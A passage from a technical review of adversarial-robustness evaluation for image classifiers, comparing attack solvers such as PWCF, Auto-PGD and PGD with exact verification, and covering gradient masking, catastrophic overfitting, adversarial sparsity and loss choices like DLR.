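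The 3,072 pixel constraints of a CIFAR-10 image would make this very slow, so PWCF combines them into one. It takes the ℓ2 norm of the amounts by which the pixels fall outside their limits, which is zero only if every pixel is valid. If two pixels are at 1.03 and −0.04 and the rest are valid, the combined value is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. PWCF also caps the loss at a value that guarantees misclassification (0.01 for the margin loss and the logarithm of the number of classes for cross-entropy). Without the cap, the solver tends to keep raising the loss instead of satisfying the constraints.

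PWCF stops when it reaches its iteration limit, or earlier if the perturbation nearly satisfies the constraints and the solver estimates that the perturbation is close to a stationary point. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, runs for a fixed number of steps. PWCF can also handle unusual distances, such as ℓ1.5 or the difference between two images' internal features in a network, but it takes about ten times as long as Auto-PGD.

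Liang and colleagues compared the two solvers on adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and CE stands for cross-entropy.

| Dataset and budget | Auto-PGD, CE | Auto-PGD, margin | PWCF, CE | PWCF, margin | Auto-PGD, both losses | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 17.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
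| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.81 | 81.06 | 81.99 | 81.02 | 80.92 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 69.44 | 67.71 | 88.71 | 68.20 | 67.33 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 42.44 | 44.06 | 42.50 | 43.52 | 40.86 | 40.46 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 46.78 | 47.54 | 73.92 | 47.72 | 45.20 | 45.12 |

With the margin loss, PWCF was about as strong as Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy, it almost failed under ℓ∞, lowering the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 90.81% to 88.71%. Liang and colleagues blame the cross-entropy gradient, which grows with the loss and can outweigh the constraints. The result depends heavily on the settings. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) reported 73.6% for the same model and loss, using an earlier version of PWCF that capped cross-entropy at 10.

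They also compared PWCF with FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, the average ℓ1 norm was 12.02 for PWCF and 13.92 for FAB. The average ℓ2 norms were close, at 1.00 for PWCF and 1.02 for FAB, and the average ℓ∞ norm was 0.0298 for both.

To compare the shapes of the perturbations, Liang and colleagues attacked an undefended model on 500 ImageNet-100 images, so that every attack would succeed. The ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norm was lowest for ℓ1 attacks, higher for ℓ2 attacks and highest for ℓ∞ attacks, as expected. For the same norm and loss, PWCF's ratios were more widely spread than Auto-PGD's. They were also more widely spread than FAB's when PWCF and FAB both searched for the smallest perturbation. Switching between cross-entropy and margin loss also changed the shapes, more for PWCF than for Auto-PGD.

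The difference from Auto-PGD is probably due in part to where the solvers stop. Auto-PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, which tends to bring different runs to the same kind of extreme point. PWCF uses a capped loss, which is flat once the model is clearly wrong, so it can stop at any perturbation just beyond where the loss levels off. The margin loss reaches its cap right at the decision boundary, while cross-entropy usually reaches its cap some way past it.

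### Why a generous budget leaves the choice to the solver

Liang and colleagues explain the variety geometrically. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, every adversarial example in the norm ball maximises it. When the budget is larger than the robustness radius, there are usually infinitely many such examples, some sparse and some dense, and the solver determines which one the evaluator sees.

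Suppose a perturbation has two coordinates, u and v, and the model is wrong when 2u + v ≥ 1. With an ℓ1 budget of 1, the sparse perturbation (1, 0) works, and so do the evenly spread (0.5, 0.5) and a region between and around them. With a budget of 0.5, the robustness radius, only (0.5, 0) works.

The perturbation found also depends on the loss. The ordinary margin loss in this example, 2u + v − 1, has a single maximum at (1, 0), so a perfect solver would always return the sparse perturbation. Perfect solvers could return different perturbations only if the loss were yes-or-no or capped. On real networks, an uncapped loss can still have many separate peaks of similar height, as Mądry and colleagues found.

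Common budgets are often larger than an image's robustness radius. Under ℓ1, PWCF gave a radius of 7.29 or less for half of the 88 CIFAR-10 images, well below the usual budget of 12.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether ℓ1 attacks find sparse perturbations because only those work. They ran three attacks on six undefended models, keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed and capping the change to each coordinate. For each of the 18 attack-model combinations, they chose the tightest tested cap that kept at least 95% of the original attack's success. Every chosen cap was 32/255 or lower. At these caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, its largest change fell by 80%, and its effective number of coordinates (the square of the ℓ1-to-ℓ2 ratio) nearly tripled.

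On one CIFAR-100 model, Auto-PGD with an ℓ1 budget of 4 succeeded on 98.26% of images even when the change to each colour value was capped at 2/255. Under this cap, using the full budget requires changing at least 510 colour values. The sparsity of ℓ1 perturbations on these models is therefore largely due to the solver. The evidence is weaker for SLIDE, because Shirian and colleagues also changed its projection when they added the cap.

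The cap sometimes made an attack more successful. On an ImageNet vision transformer, Auto-PGD fooled the model on 63.50% of images without a cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack missed adversarial examples on at least 3.75% of the images. Finding the flatter perturbations takes a separate search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations to the cap instead of applying it throughout the attack, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower. On adversarially trained models, where budgets are tighter, the effect of a cap varied more.

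### Whether reliable robust accuracy is attainable

Liang and colleagues recommend combining as many solvers as possible, because each may find perturbations that the others miss. They add that there may be infinitely many perturbation patterns, in which case measuring robust accuracy faithfully may be impossible, "in principle" according to the workshop paper and "in practice" according to the longer one.

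The longer paper's wording is more defensible. One adversarial example is enough to count an image as a failure, so measuring robust accuracy does not require finding them all. An image with infinitely many is usually easy to break. The hard images have only a few small regions of adversarial examples, and the variety of solutions for easy images is weak evidence about the hard ones. In the experiment that measured the shapes, every attack succeeded on every image, so combining the solvers could not have changed the score. Exact verification can also determine robust accuracy for small networks, so the task is not impossible in general.

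On the defended models, adding PWCF to Auto-PGD with both losses lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.40 percentage points, or 20 of the 5,000 ImageNet-100 images. Adding a second loss to Auto-PGD lowered it more, by up to 1.58 points. These results support using varied attacks, but they do not show that the remaining error is small, because two solvers that miss the same images would also produce small differences.

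### Whether trained models resist only familiar patterns

*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) provides a useful test of Liang and colleagues' warning that a model may be robust only to the patterns it was trained on. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks under three norms, using 100 PGD steps and ten restarts.

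| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞, 0.031 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 84.6% | 48.8% | 62.3% | 15.0% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 82.1% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 19.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 89.3% | 28.8% | 67.3% | 31.8% |

The strict version of the claim is wrong, because the network trained with ℓ∞ PGD came within five points of the one trained on ℓ2 perturbations, despite having none in its own training. Its robustness to ℓ1 perturbations was poor, but this reflects their larger size as well as their unfamiliar shape. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change 12 colour values across their whole range, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 3.5, seven times the ℓ2 budget in the table.

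The same problem affects Liang and colleagues' evidence. They report that two ImageNet-100 models, one trained on ℓ2 attacks and one on perceptual attacks, had 0% accuracy under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 1,200. But PWCF's average ℓ1 radius on the perceptually trained model was only 408. A budget about three times that would make the model misclassify most images, whatever attacks it was trained on.

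Tramèr and Boneh offer a different reason for poor transfer between norms. In their simplified task, each input has one strong feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. An ℓ1 attack can reverse the strong feature by making a large change to one coordinate, while an ℓ∞ attack can reverse the weak features by making small changes to all coordinates. They prove that, for suitable attack budgets, no classifier can average better than 50% accuracy across the two attacks. If real data behaves similarly, training on more perturbation patterns will not be enough to make a model robust to both.

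### How ℓ∞ training moves ℓ2 perturbations

Araujo and colleagues examined where adversarial examples lie before and after ℓ∞ training. Their budgets were 0.031 in ℓ∞ and 0.83 in ℓ2, which give a cube and a round ball of similar volume. They mainly used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. It minimises the ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to fool the model, and adjusts the penalty's weight by binary search.

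On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, 70% of the perturbations the attack found were inside both the ℓ∞ cube and the ℓ2 ball. After ℓ∞ adversarial training, only 29% were inside both, and 71% were inside the ball but outside the cube, meaning they changed some pixels by more than 0.031. Training had removed many of the nearby adversarial examples in the cube, and the attack found others outside it.

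The result is less clear-cut than Araujo and colleagues suggest. They report 0% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack after training, but 37% under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 0.83. Either PGD missed adversarial examples inside the ball for more than a third of the images, or some of the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were outside it. A revised version, *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020), omits the 0% result and replaces the percentages with a chart that has a separate region for perturbations outside the ball. The shift out of the cube appears in both versions.

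With an ℓ∞ budget, PGD's perturbations were also closer to the corners of the ℓ∞ cube on a network trained against ℓ2 attacks than on the undefended network. Their average ℓ2 length was 1.40 on the undefended network and 1.64 on the trained one. A corner has an ℓ2 length of 1.72, so the distortion ratio rose from about 0.81 to 0.95. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found the same contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained models with the Frank-Wolfe attack.

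Patil and colleagues studied the directions of perturbations rather than their size. They generated ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations for CIFAR-10 images on an ordinary network and on one trained with TRADES against ℓ∞ attacks. For each network, they applied singular value decomposition to the ℓ2 perturbations, which gives perpendicular directions in decreasing order of how much of the perturbations' squared length they account for. They then measured how strongly, on average, each type of perturbation pointed along each direction.

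On the ordinary network, the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations were spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. On the robust network, all three types were concentrated in the first 250, and their average squared projection onto any later direction was less than 10% of the maximum. Patil and colleagues attribute this to a flatter decision boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat around an image, attacks under different norms have to cross it in much the same direction. A curved boundary can be closest to the image in different directions under different norms.

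Even with the 10% threshold, the directions outside those 250 could have a large total. If each of the other 2,822 had 5% of the maximum, they would add up to 141 times the maximum, while the first 250 could add up to at most 250 times it. The analysis also pools all the images, so it does not show that the three attacks find similar perturbations for any one image. Still, the overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea that ℓ1 attacks succeed on robust networks only by using unfamiliar directions. Despite this overlap, accuracy under TRADES training was only 19.8% against ℓ1 attacks, compared with 59.6% against ℓ2 attacks.

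## Adversarial examples that projected gradient descent misses

Running a second attack can reveal adversarial examples that the first one missed, but not those that both missed. To count all of PGD's misses, an evaluator needs to know whether each image has an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size. Exact solvers can determine this for small networks. For larger ones, researchers look for indirect signs that PGD missed some, such as a model that seems to resist large perturbations but not small ones.

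### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues formulated the search for an adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The ℓ∞ cube, the pixel range and most of a network's layers are already linear, so the remaining task is to encode the ReLUs.

Suppose a ReLU receives t and returns y = max(0, t), and that t stays between l and u under every allowed perturbation. If l is at least zero, y always equals t, and if u is at most zero, y is always zero. Otherwise the encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

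y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the constraint y ≤ u·a forces y to be zero. When a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ t, so y must equal t.

The solver looks for an allowed input on which a wrong class has a larger logit than the true one. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem linear and fast to solve, but allows outputs that the real network cannot produce. If this looser problem has no solution, the image is robust. If it has one, the solver may have to fix some variables at 0 or 1 and solve each case separately.

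Good limits l and u keep the number of cases small. One of the MNIST networks has 4,804 ReLUs, but at a budget of 0.1 only about 121 of them could be either on or off for a typical image. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image and handled more than 95% of images without splitting into cases. A network with the same architecture but trained on PGD examples had 546 such ReLUs. On that network, the solver took 136 seconds per image and left about 3% of the images undecided.

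The table compares PGD with the exact results. The last column gives PGD's misses as a share of the images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the budget. A range means the solver ran out of time on some images.

| Network | Budget | Unaltered images | Under PGD | True robust accuracy | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
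| MNIST, convolutional | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 49.80–50.16% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 8/255 | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% | 18–23% |

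PGD overestimated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points at the largest MNIST perturbation budget, and by about three points or less on the other networks. The smaller errors arose because most images either were robust or were misclassified without any perturbation. On every network, PGD failed to find an adversarial example for at least one in ten of the correctly classified images that an attack could break.

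The fully connected network was trained on PGD examples. The other networks were trained by minimising a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which also makes them easier to verify. PGD's error on these networks may not carry over to the much larger adversarially trained models on public leaderboards.

### Small basins of attraction

The exact solver can also find each image's robustness radius. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable MNIST images by radius, in steps of 0.01, and ran PGD once on each image from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the radius was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the radius approached ε.

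Basins of attraction can explain why PGD misses some adversarial examples. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which PGD reaches it. With one uniformly random start, PGD's chance of success is the share of the allowed set that the basins cover. If an image's robustness radius is much smaller than ε, more of the allowed set is probably adversarial, and the basins are probably larger too.

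The size of the adversarial region doesn't determine the size of its basin. Suppose the perturbation is a single coordinate δ between −1 and 1, and the model is wrong only when δ is above 0.95. If the loss rises steadily from −1 to 1, PGD succeeds from every starting point, even though the adversarial region covers only 2.5% of the range. If the loss instead falls until δ reaches 0.8 and then rises, PGD succeeds only when it starts between 0.8 and 1, so the basin is a tenth of the range. A single run from a random starting point then fails 90% of the time, and 20 such runs all fail 12% of the time.

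A radius close to ε can therefore make PGD fail only when the loss is also bent. On a linear classifier, PGD with enough steps finds an adversarial example even if the radius equals ε exactly. Tjeng and colleagues measured success rates, not basin volumes, so their results fit this explanation but don't directly confirm it. They also found that, at the same small radius, PGD did worse on networks trained for larger budgets, which radius alone cannot explain.

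The sharp fall near ε led to a warning that someone could make a network look robust under PGD, while leaving it vulnerable, by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just below ε. Adversarial training might partly do this by accident, because it corrects only the adversarial examples that PGD finds.

### Networks that hide adversarial examples on purpose

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with hidden adversarial examples to test verifiers, the programs meant to prove robustness. When a verifier reports that an image is robust and no attack can break it, it is hard to tell whether the proof is sound. If the image has a known adversarial example that the attacks missed, the verifier's result must be wrong.

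For each chosen input, they drew a random perturbation with every coordinate close to its limit, between rε and ε in size for some r below 1, and picked a random wrong class. They then trained the network on two objectives at once. The first was to predict that class at the planted perturbation. The second was ordinary adversarial training, which removed the adversarial examples that PGD could find elsewhere.

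The two objectives conflict. A large margin for the wrong class made the planted example easier for attacks to find, so Zhou and colleagues capped the margin. They also trained on perturbations from several recent rounds, because correcting the network on a new perturbation tended to undo its correction on older ones. Finally, they discarded every planted example that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden examples across 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

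These networks show that gradient attacks can miss adversarial examples that certainly exist. They don't provide an estimate of how common such examples are in practice, because Zhou and colleagues trained on synthetic data and kept only the cases where attacks failed. The planted perturbations are close to corners of the cube, so an attack can miss adversarial examples even in the region where PGD usually ends up.

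The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. An earlier competition had already shown the need for such a test, when Marabou reported proving every property in a set of vision-transformer problems. The organisers later traced that result to a fault in how Marabou used an outside solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of the benchmark in which every problem has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports robustness on any of them probably has a bug.

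Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses mixed-integer programming, an exact method, for smaller networks. They also changed the competition's rules so that adversarial examples must lie exactly within the allowed set. Earlier rules accepted inputs slightly outside it to allow for rounding errors, so one program could prove an image robust while another produced an accepted adversarial example for it. Rounding matters most when the robustness radius almost equals ε, and PGD is also least reliable on those images.

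### Overestimates in ordinarily trained networks

PGD can also fail on networks that nobody designed to resist it. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three causes of overestimated robustness in such networks and proposes a correction for each.

The most important cause of missed adversarial examples is a loss so close to zero that the computer cannot calculate a useful gradient. With two classes, a logit lead of 20 gives the true class a probability of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. Large weights can produce such a lead, since doubling all the logits doubles the lead without changing any prediction. This is a form of gradient masking. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected it by targeting the second most likely class, which makes the loss large.

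Another cause is that ReLUs can switch on or off during a step, and max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several inputs, can switch to a different input. The gradient is computed with the units as they were before the step, so it may be wrong afterwards. In one small CIFAR-10 network, a single FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and changed the selected input in 20.6% of the max-pooling units. The correction is to compute the gradient as though these units were smooth.

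The table gives measured accuracy at ε = 4/255 before and after both corrections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 28.66% | 6.89% | 6.26% | 0.07% |
| SVHN, wide residual | 49.74% | 34.30% | 4.06% | 3.69% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% | 4.22% |
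| TinyImageNet, wide residual | 19.78% | 2.88% | 2.02% | 0.36% |

FGSM overestimated robustness by up to 22 percentage points, and PGD by up to six. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost less than one point under the corrected PGD attack, from 65.58% to 64.82%.

The remaining cause is that some networks need more PGD steps than others. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with increasingly strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Its accuracy was 7.11% after five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty, but fell below 0.1% after 100 steps. Estimating the curvature of the loss to choose PGD's starting point gave a stronger attack for the same number of gradient computations. Starting roughly in the direction where the gradient changes fastest lowered accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and starting with a quasi-Newton step, which uses curvature to correct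 the gradient's direction, lowered it to 3.60%.

PGD can need many steps to break an adversarially trained model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* records the step at which each image was first misclassified during 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1. An ordinary clothing classifier typically failed after the first step. For a classifier adversarially trained at the same ε, the failures were spread across the 20 steps, so a shorter attack would have counted some vulnerable images as robust.

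Errors of a few points can distort a comparison. In one test with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, Lee and Chandrakasan found that a network with 16 times as many units per layer was 10.14 points more accurate under PGD than the original, but only 0.41 points more accurate after the corrections. In another, removing most of a network's weights seemed to reduce robust accuracy by more than 25 points, but the corrected drop was under one point. The larger networks had seemed much more robust because their losses were closer to zero.

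Lee and Chandrakasan also attacked three of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues had studied with the exact solver:

| Network | PGD, Tjeng and colleagues | PGD, Lee and Chandrakasan | PGD, corrected | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 80.30% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81–75.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 51.77% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80–50.16% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 23.48% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40–22.71% |

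On the MNIST network, changing the settings and applying the corrections removed about two-thirds of the original error. On the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the corrected attack came within half a point of the true value. Many of PGD's misses are therefore due to the particular version of the attack used. Some misses remain, and Lee and Chandrakasan concede that they may not have identified every cause.

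### Catastrophic overfitting

An attack that tests only large perturbations can miss smaller ones that work. The clearest case comes from training on FGSM examples, which takes much less computation than training on PGD examples. At first the network becomes robust to both attacks. Then, often within a single pass through the training data, its accuracy under FGSM jumps and its accuracy under PGD drops to zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It probably explains why the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

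Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, followed a CIFAR-10 network through such a collapse, which came at epoch 13 with a budget of 8/255. They computed the FGSM perturbation for each test image, scaled it to different fractions of its length and measured accuracy at each.

Before the collapse, longer perturbations lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length, higher at 60% and higher still at 100%. Changing each colour value by 1.6/255 therefore made the network misclassify more images than changing it by 8/255 with the same signs.

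A network can reach this state because FGSM training computes the loss only at the corner where the FGSM step ends, so training can lower that loss without making the network classify points along the step correctly. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) likewise suggests that training with large steps may lower the loss near the boundary of the allowed set while raising it inside.

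Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tracked the collapse batch by batch and found that PGD accuracy fell to zero first. During that fall, perturbations along the FGSM direction became ineffective at every length, so PGD must have been succeeding in other directions. The short FGSM perturbations became more damaging than the long ones only later. The weak spot along the FGSM direction is therefore a late effect of the collapse and cannot be its whole cause.

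Shorter perturbations don't become more effective than longer ones in every collapse either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained another network with single-step DeepFool, an attack that adjusts the length of its perturbation to each image. That network also lost its robustness to PGD, but longer perturbations along the training direction remained more effective. The attack had instead begun to produce perturbations too short to be useful for training.

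Multi-step PGD usually exposes catastrophic overfitting at once. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network with 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 78.4% under FGSM, but 0.0% under both AutoAttack and PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. If PGD starts from the unaltered image with steps of ε/4, its first step lands at 25% of the full FGSM perturbation, close to the weakest point. PGD then recomputes the gradient and can change direction. Catastrophic overfitting is a reason not to test a model only at the edge of its perturbation budget, as FGSM does, but it doesn't reveal a general defect in PGD.

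### A warning sign in Frank-Wolfe perturbations

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that the distortion ratio drops in FGSM-trained models when catastrophic overfitting occurs. In one such CIFAR-10 network, the ratio for ten-step Frank-Wolfe perturbations fell at the same time as accuracy under ten-step PGD. The ratio stayed high throughout in a network trained on Frank-Wolfe examples.

The general formula for the ratio explains the connection. If w_l is the weight of the corner chosen at step l, and β_lj is the angle between the corners chosen at steps l and j, the ratio is

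√( 1 − 2 Σ_{l<j} w_l w_j (1 − cos β_lj) ).

Changes in the gradient's sign widen these angles, so a low ratio means that the loss is nonlinear inside the cube, where the FGSM-trained network had become vulnerable.

The signal appears even when the attack is weak. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack on 1,000 validation images. The ratios were high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust, and shifted downwards from about epoch 23 as its robustness collapsed. The attack fooled the network on only 16% of the images, so its success rate alone would have given little sign of the collapse. They used the ratio to control training, adding attack steps when it fell below a threshold and halving the number of steps when it was above.

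This is a useful check during training, but it doesn't measure robust accuracy, because a model with consistent gradients can still be easy to fool.

### How rare adversarial perturbations are

Robust accuracy counts an image with one adversarial perturbation the same as an image with billions. To distinguish these cases, Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj proposed adversarial sparsity in *How many perturbations break this model?*. It measures how far one must search from a random perturbation to find an adversarial one.

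For an ℓ2 budget, sparsity is the smallest angle α for which some adversarial perturbation of length exactly ε lies within α of a random direction u, averaged over many choices of u. For an ℓ∞ budget, the starting point is a random corner of the cube, with the coordinates in a random order. Sparsity is the smallest m for which changing only the first m coordinates can produce an adversarial example, again on average. In both cases, a higher value means adversarial perturbations are harder to find.

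Olivier and Raj estimated the smallest α or m by binary search. At each trial value, they ran PGD with an extra projection that kept the perturbation inside the permitted region. They used 100 random directions per image and averaged over 1,000 images already known to be vulnerable. Because the search uses PGD, any adversarial perturbation it misses makes the estimated sparsity too high.

Sparsity was much higher for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks than for ordinary ones. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it was 0.180 radians (about 10°) for an undefended network and 0.553 radians (about 32°) for the same architecture trained with PGD. With an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57 and 277 coordinates.

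A flat decision boundary gives a sense of what these angles mean. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the most harmful one, so tilting it by α gives a harmful component of about ε · sin α. The model fails when this component reaches the robustness radius r, which gives

α ≈ arcsin(r/ε).

An angle of 0.180 then corresponds to a radius of 0.18ε, and about 1 part in 10²³ of the sphere is adversarial. An angle of 0.553 corresponds to a radius of 0.53ε and about 1 part in 10²¹⁷. Random sampling would almost never find an adversarial perturbation, even on the undefended network. The formula also shows that sparsity and the robustness radius contain the same information when the boundary is flat, so sparsity adds information only where the boundary curves.

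Olivier and Raj prove that under ℓ∞, if the k adversarial corners are scattered at random, sparsity varies roughly as d − log₂ k, so each additional coordinate of sparsity means about half as many adversarial corners. Real adversarial examples may be clustered, in which case high sparsity need not mean few adversarial corners. For example, if the model failed whenever one particular pixel value increased, half of all corners would be adversarial. Sparsity would be 0 from those corners and about 1,536 on average from the others. The overall average would be about 768, well above the value for any defended network they tested.

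### Models with the same robust accuracy

Sparsity can distinguish models that have the same or nearly the same robust accuracy. Three adversarially trained models each had 57.5% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget, but their sparsities were 209, 227 and 230. Under the ℓ2 budget, two models with robust accuracies of 80.4% and 80.5% had sparsities of 0.545 and 0.590.

Comparisons between models with different accuracies are harder to interpret. The ℓ∞ model with the highest robust accuracy (65.83%) had the lowest sparsity (202) of the defended models. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images that had few adversarial perturbations. Since sparsity is measured only on vulnerable images, the images still in the measure have more adversarial perturbations on average, and sparsity falls even though the model has improved.

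Olivier and Raj also tested older defences that alter an image before classifying it. All had 0% robust accuracy under strong attacks, but compressing images as JPEG files raised ℓ∞ sparsity from 57 to 81, and combining feature squeezing with spatial smoothing raised it to 87. None of the defences improved ℓ2 sparsity. They conclude that some of the defences remove a portion of the adversarial perturbations under ℓ∞. However, these defences also make gradients harder to compute, and a weaker PGD search would also raise the sparsity estimates.

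### Sparsity at the training budget

Another experiment varied the ℓ2 budget on a network trained with a budget of 0.5. Sparsity fell overall as the budget grew, as expected, because a larger perturbation can do more harm. But it had a small peak at 0.5, so adversarial perturbations were slightly rarer at the training budget than at somewhat smaller ones. Olivier and Raj found a similar pattern under ℓ∞.

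One interpretation they offer is that, for some images, adversarial training removes harmful perturbations from the sphere at distance ε but leaves some inside it. That would be a mild version of catastrophic overfitting in a network trained with multi-step PGD. The measure is especially sensitive to this effect because it considers only perturbations at distance ε.

The peak could also come from a change in which images are included in the average. As the budget grows, more images become vulnerable, and each has very few adversarial perturbations at first. If training gives many images a robustness radius close to 0.5, they would enter together around that budget and raise the average. Measuring sparsity on a fixed set of images, and searching the interior as well as the sphere, would help distinguish the two explanations.

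Olivier and Raj recommend keeping robust accuracy as the main measure for comparing strong defences. Their comparisons of sparsity assume that adversarial regions have similar widths in different models, but they did not measure those widths. A model with a few wide regions could have the same sparsity as one with many narrow ones.

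## Loss functions, masked gradients and false robustness

PGD follows the gradient of a surrogate loss, and that gradient can be zero, random or wrong even when an adversarial example is easy to reach. The cause may be the loss function, the defence or the code that computes the gradient. The evaluation then overestimates the model's robust accuracy.

### How confidence removes the gradient

Write zᵢ for the logits and pᵢ for the probabilities that the model computes from them. Croce and Hein give the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image as

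∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇zᵢ.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss equals Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y). Each wrong class contributes in proportion to its probability, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the true class.

PGD discards the gradient's length, so a small gradient does no harm until rounding corrupts it, as in some of the ordinarily trained networks that Lee and Chandrakasan attacked. Suppose the true class has a logit of 3 and two wrong classes have logits of 1 and 0. Multiplying all three by a positive constant a leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes the numbers in the gradient:

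| a | p of the true class | p of the runner-up | p of the last class | p_y − 1 in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 | −0.609 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | −0.156 |
| 10 | about 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 |
| 100 | about 1 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10⁻¹³⁰ | 0 |

At a = 100, even the wrong classes' probabilities are too small to represent as 32-bit numbers, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. At a = 10, the gradient is nonzero but lacks the term for the true class. If brightening a pixel raises the true class's logit by 3 per unit and the runner-up's by 1, it lowers the loss. But without that term the computed gradient is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel.

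Scaling the logits also changes the attack even when nothing is rounded. At a = 0.1, the runner-up's weight in the gradient is 1.1 times that of the last class, and at a = 10 it is about 22,000 times as large. PGD therefore pushes the input toward all the wrong classes together when a model's logits are small, but only toward the runner-up when they are large.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a defended CIFAR-10 model with a perturbation budget of 0.031. They ran 100 steps of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to measure the model's robustness much more accurately.

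### Losses that depend less on confidence

The margin loss, max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y, has the gradient ∇z_j − ∇z_y, where j is the wrong class with the largest logit. Neither term is multiplied by a probability, so high confidence can't shrink them. The loss still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove this dependence:

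DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃),

where z_π₁ is the largest logit and z_π₃ the third largest. The loss is positive only when the model is wrong, and it lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right.

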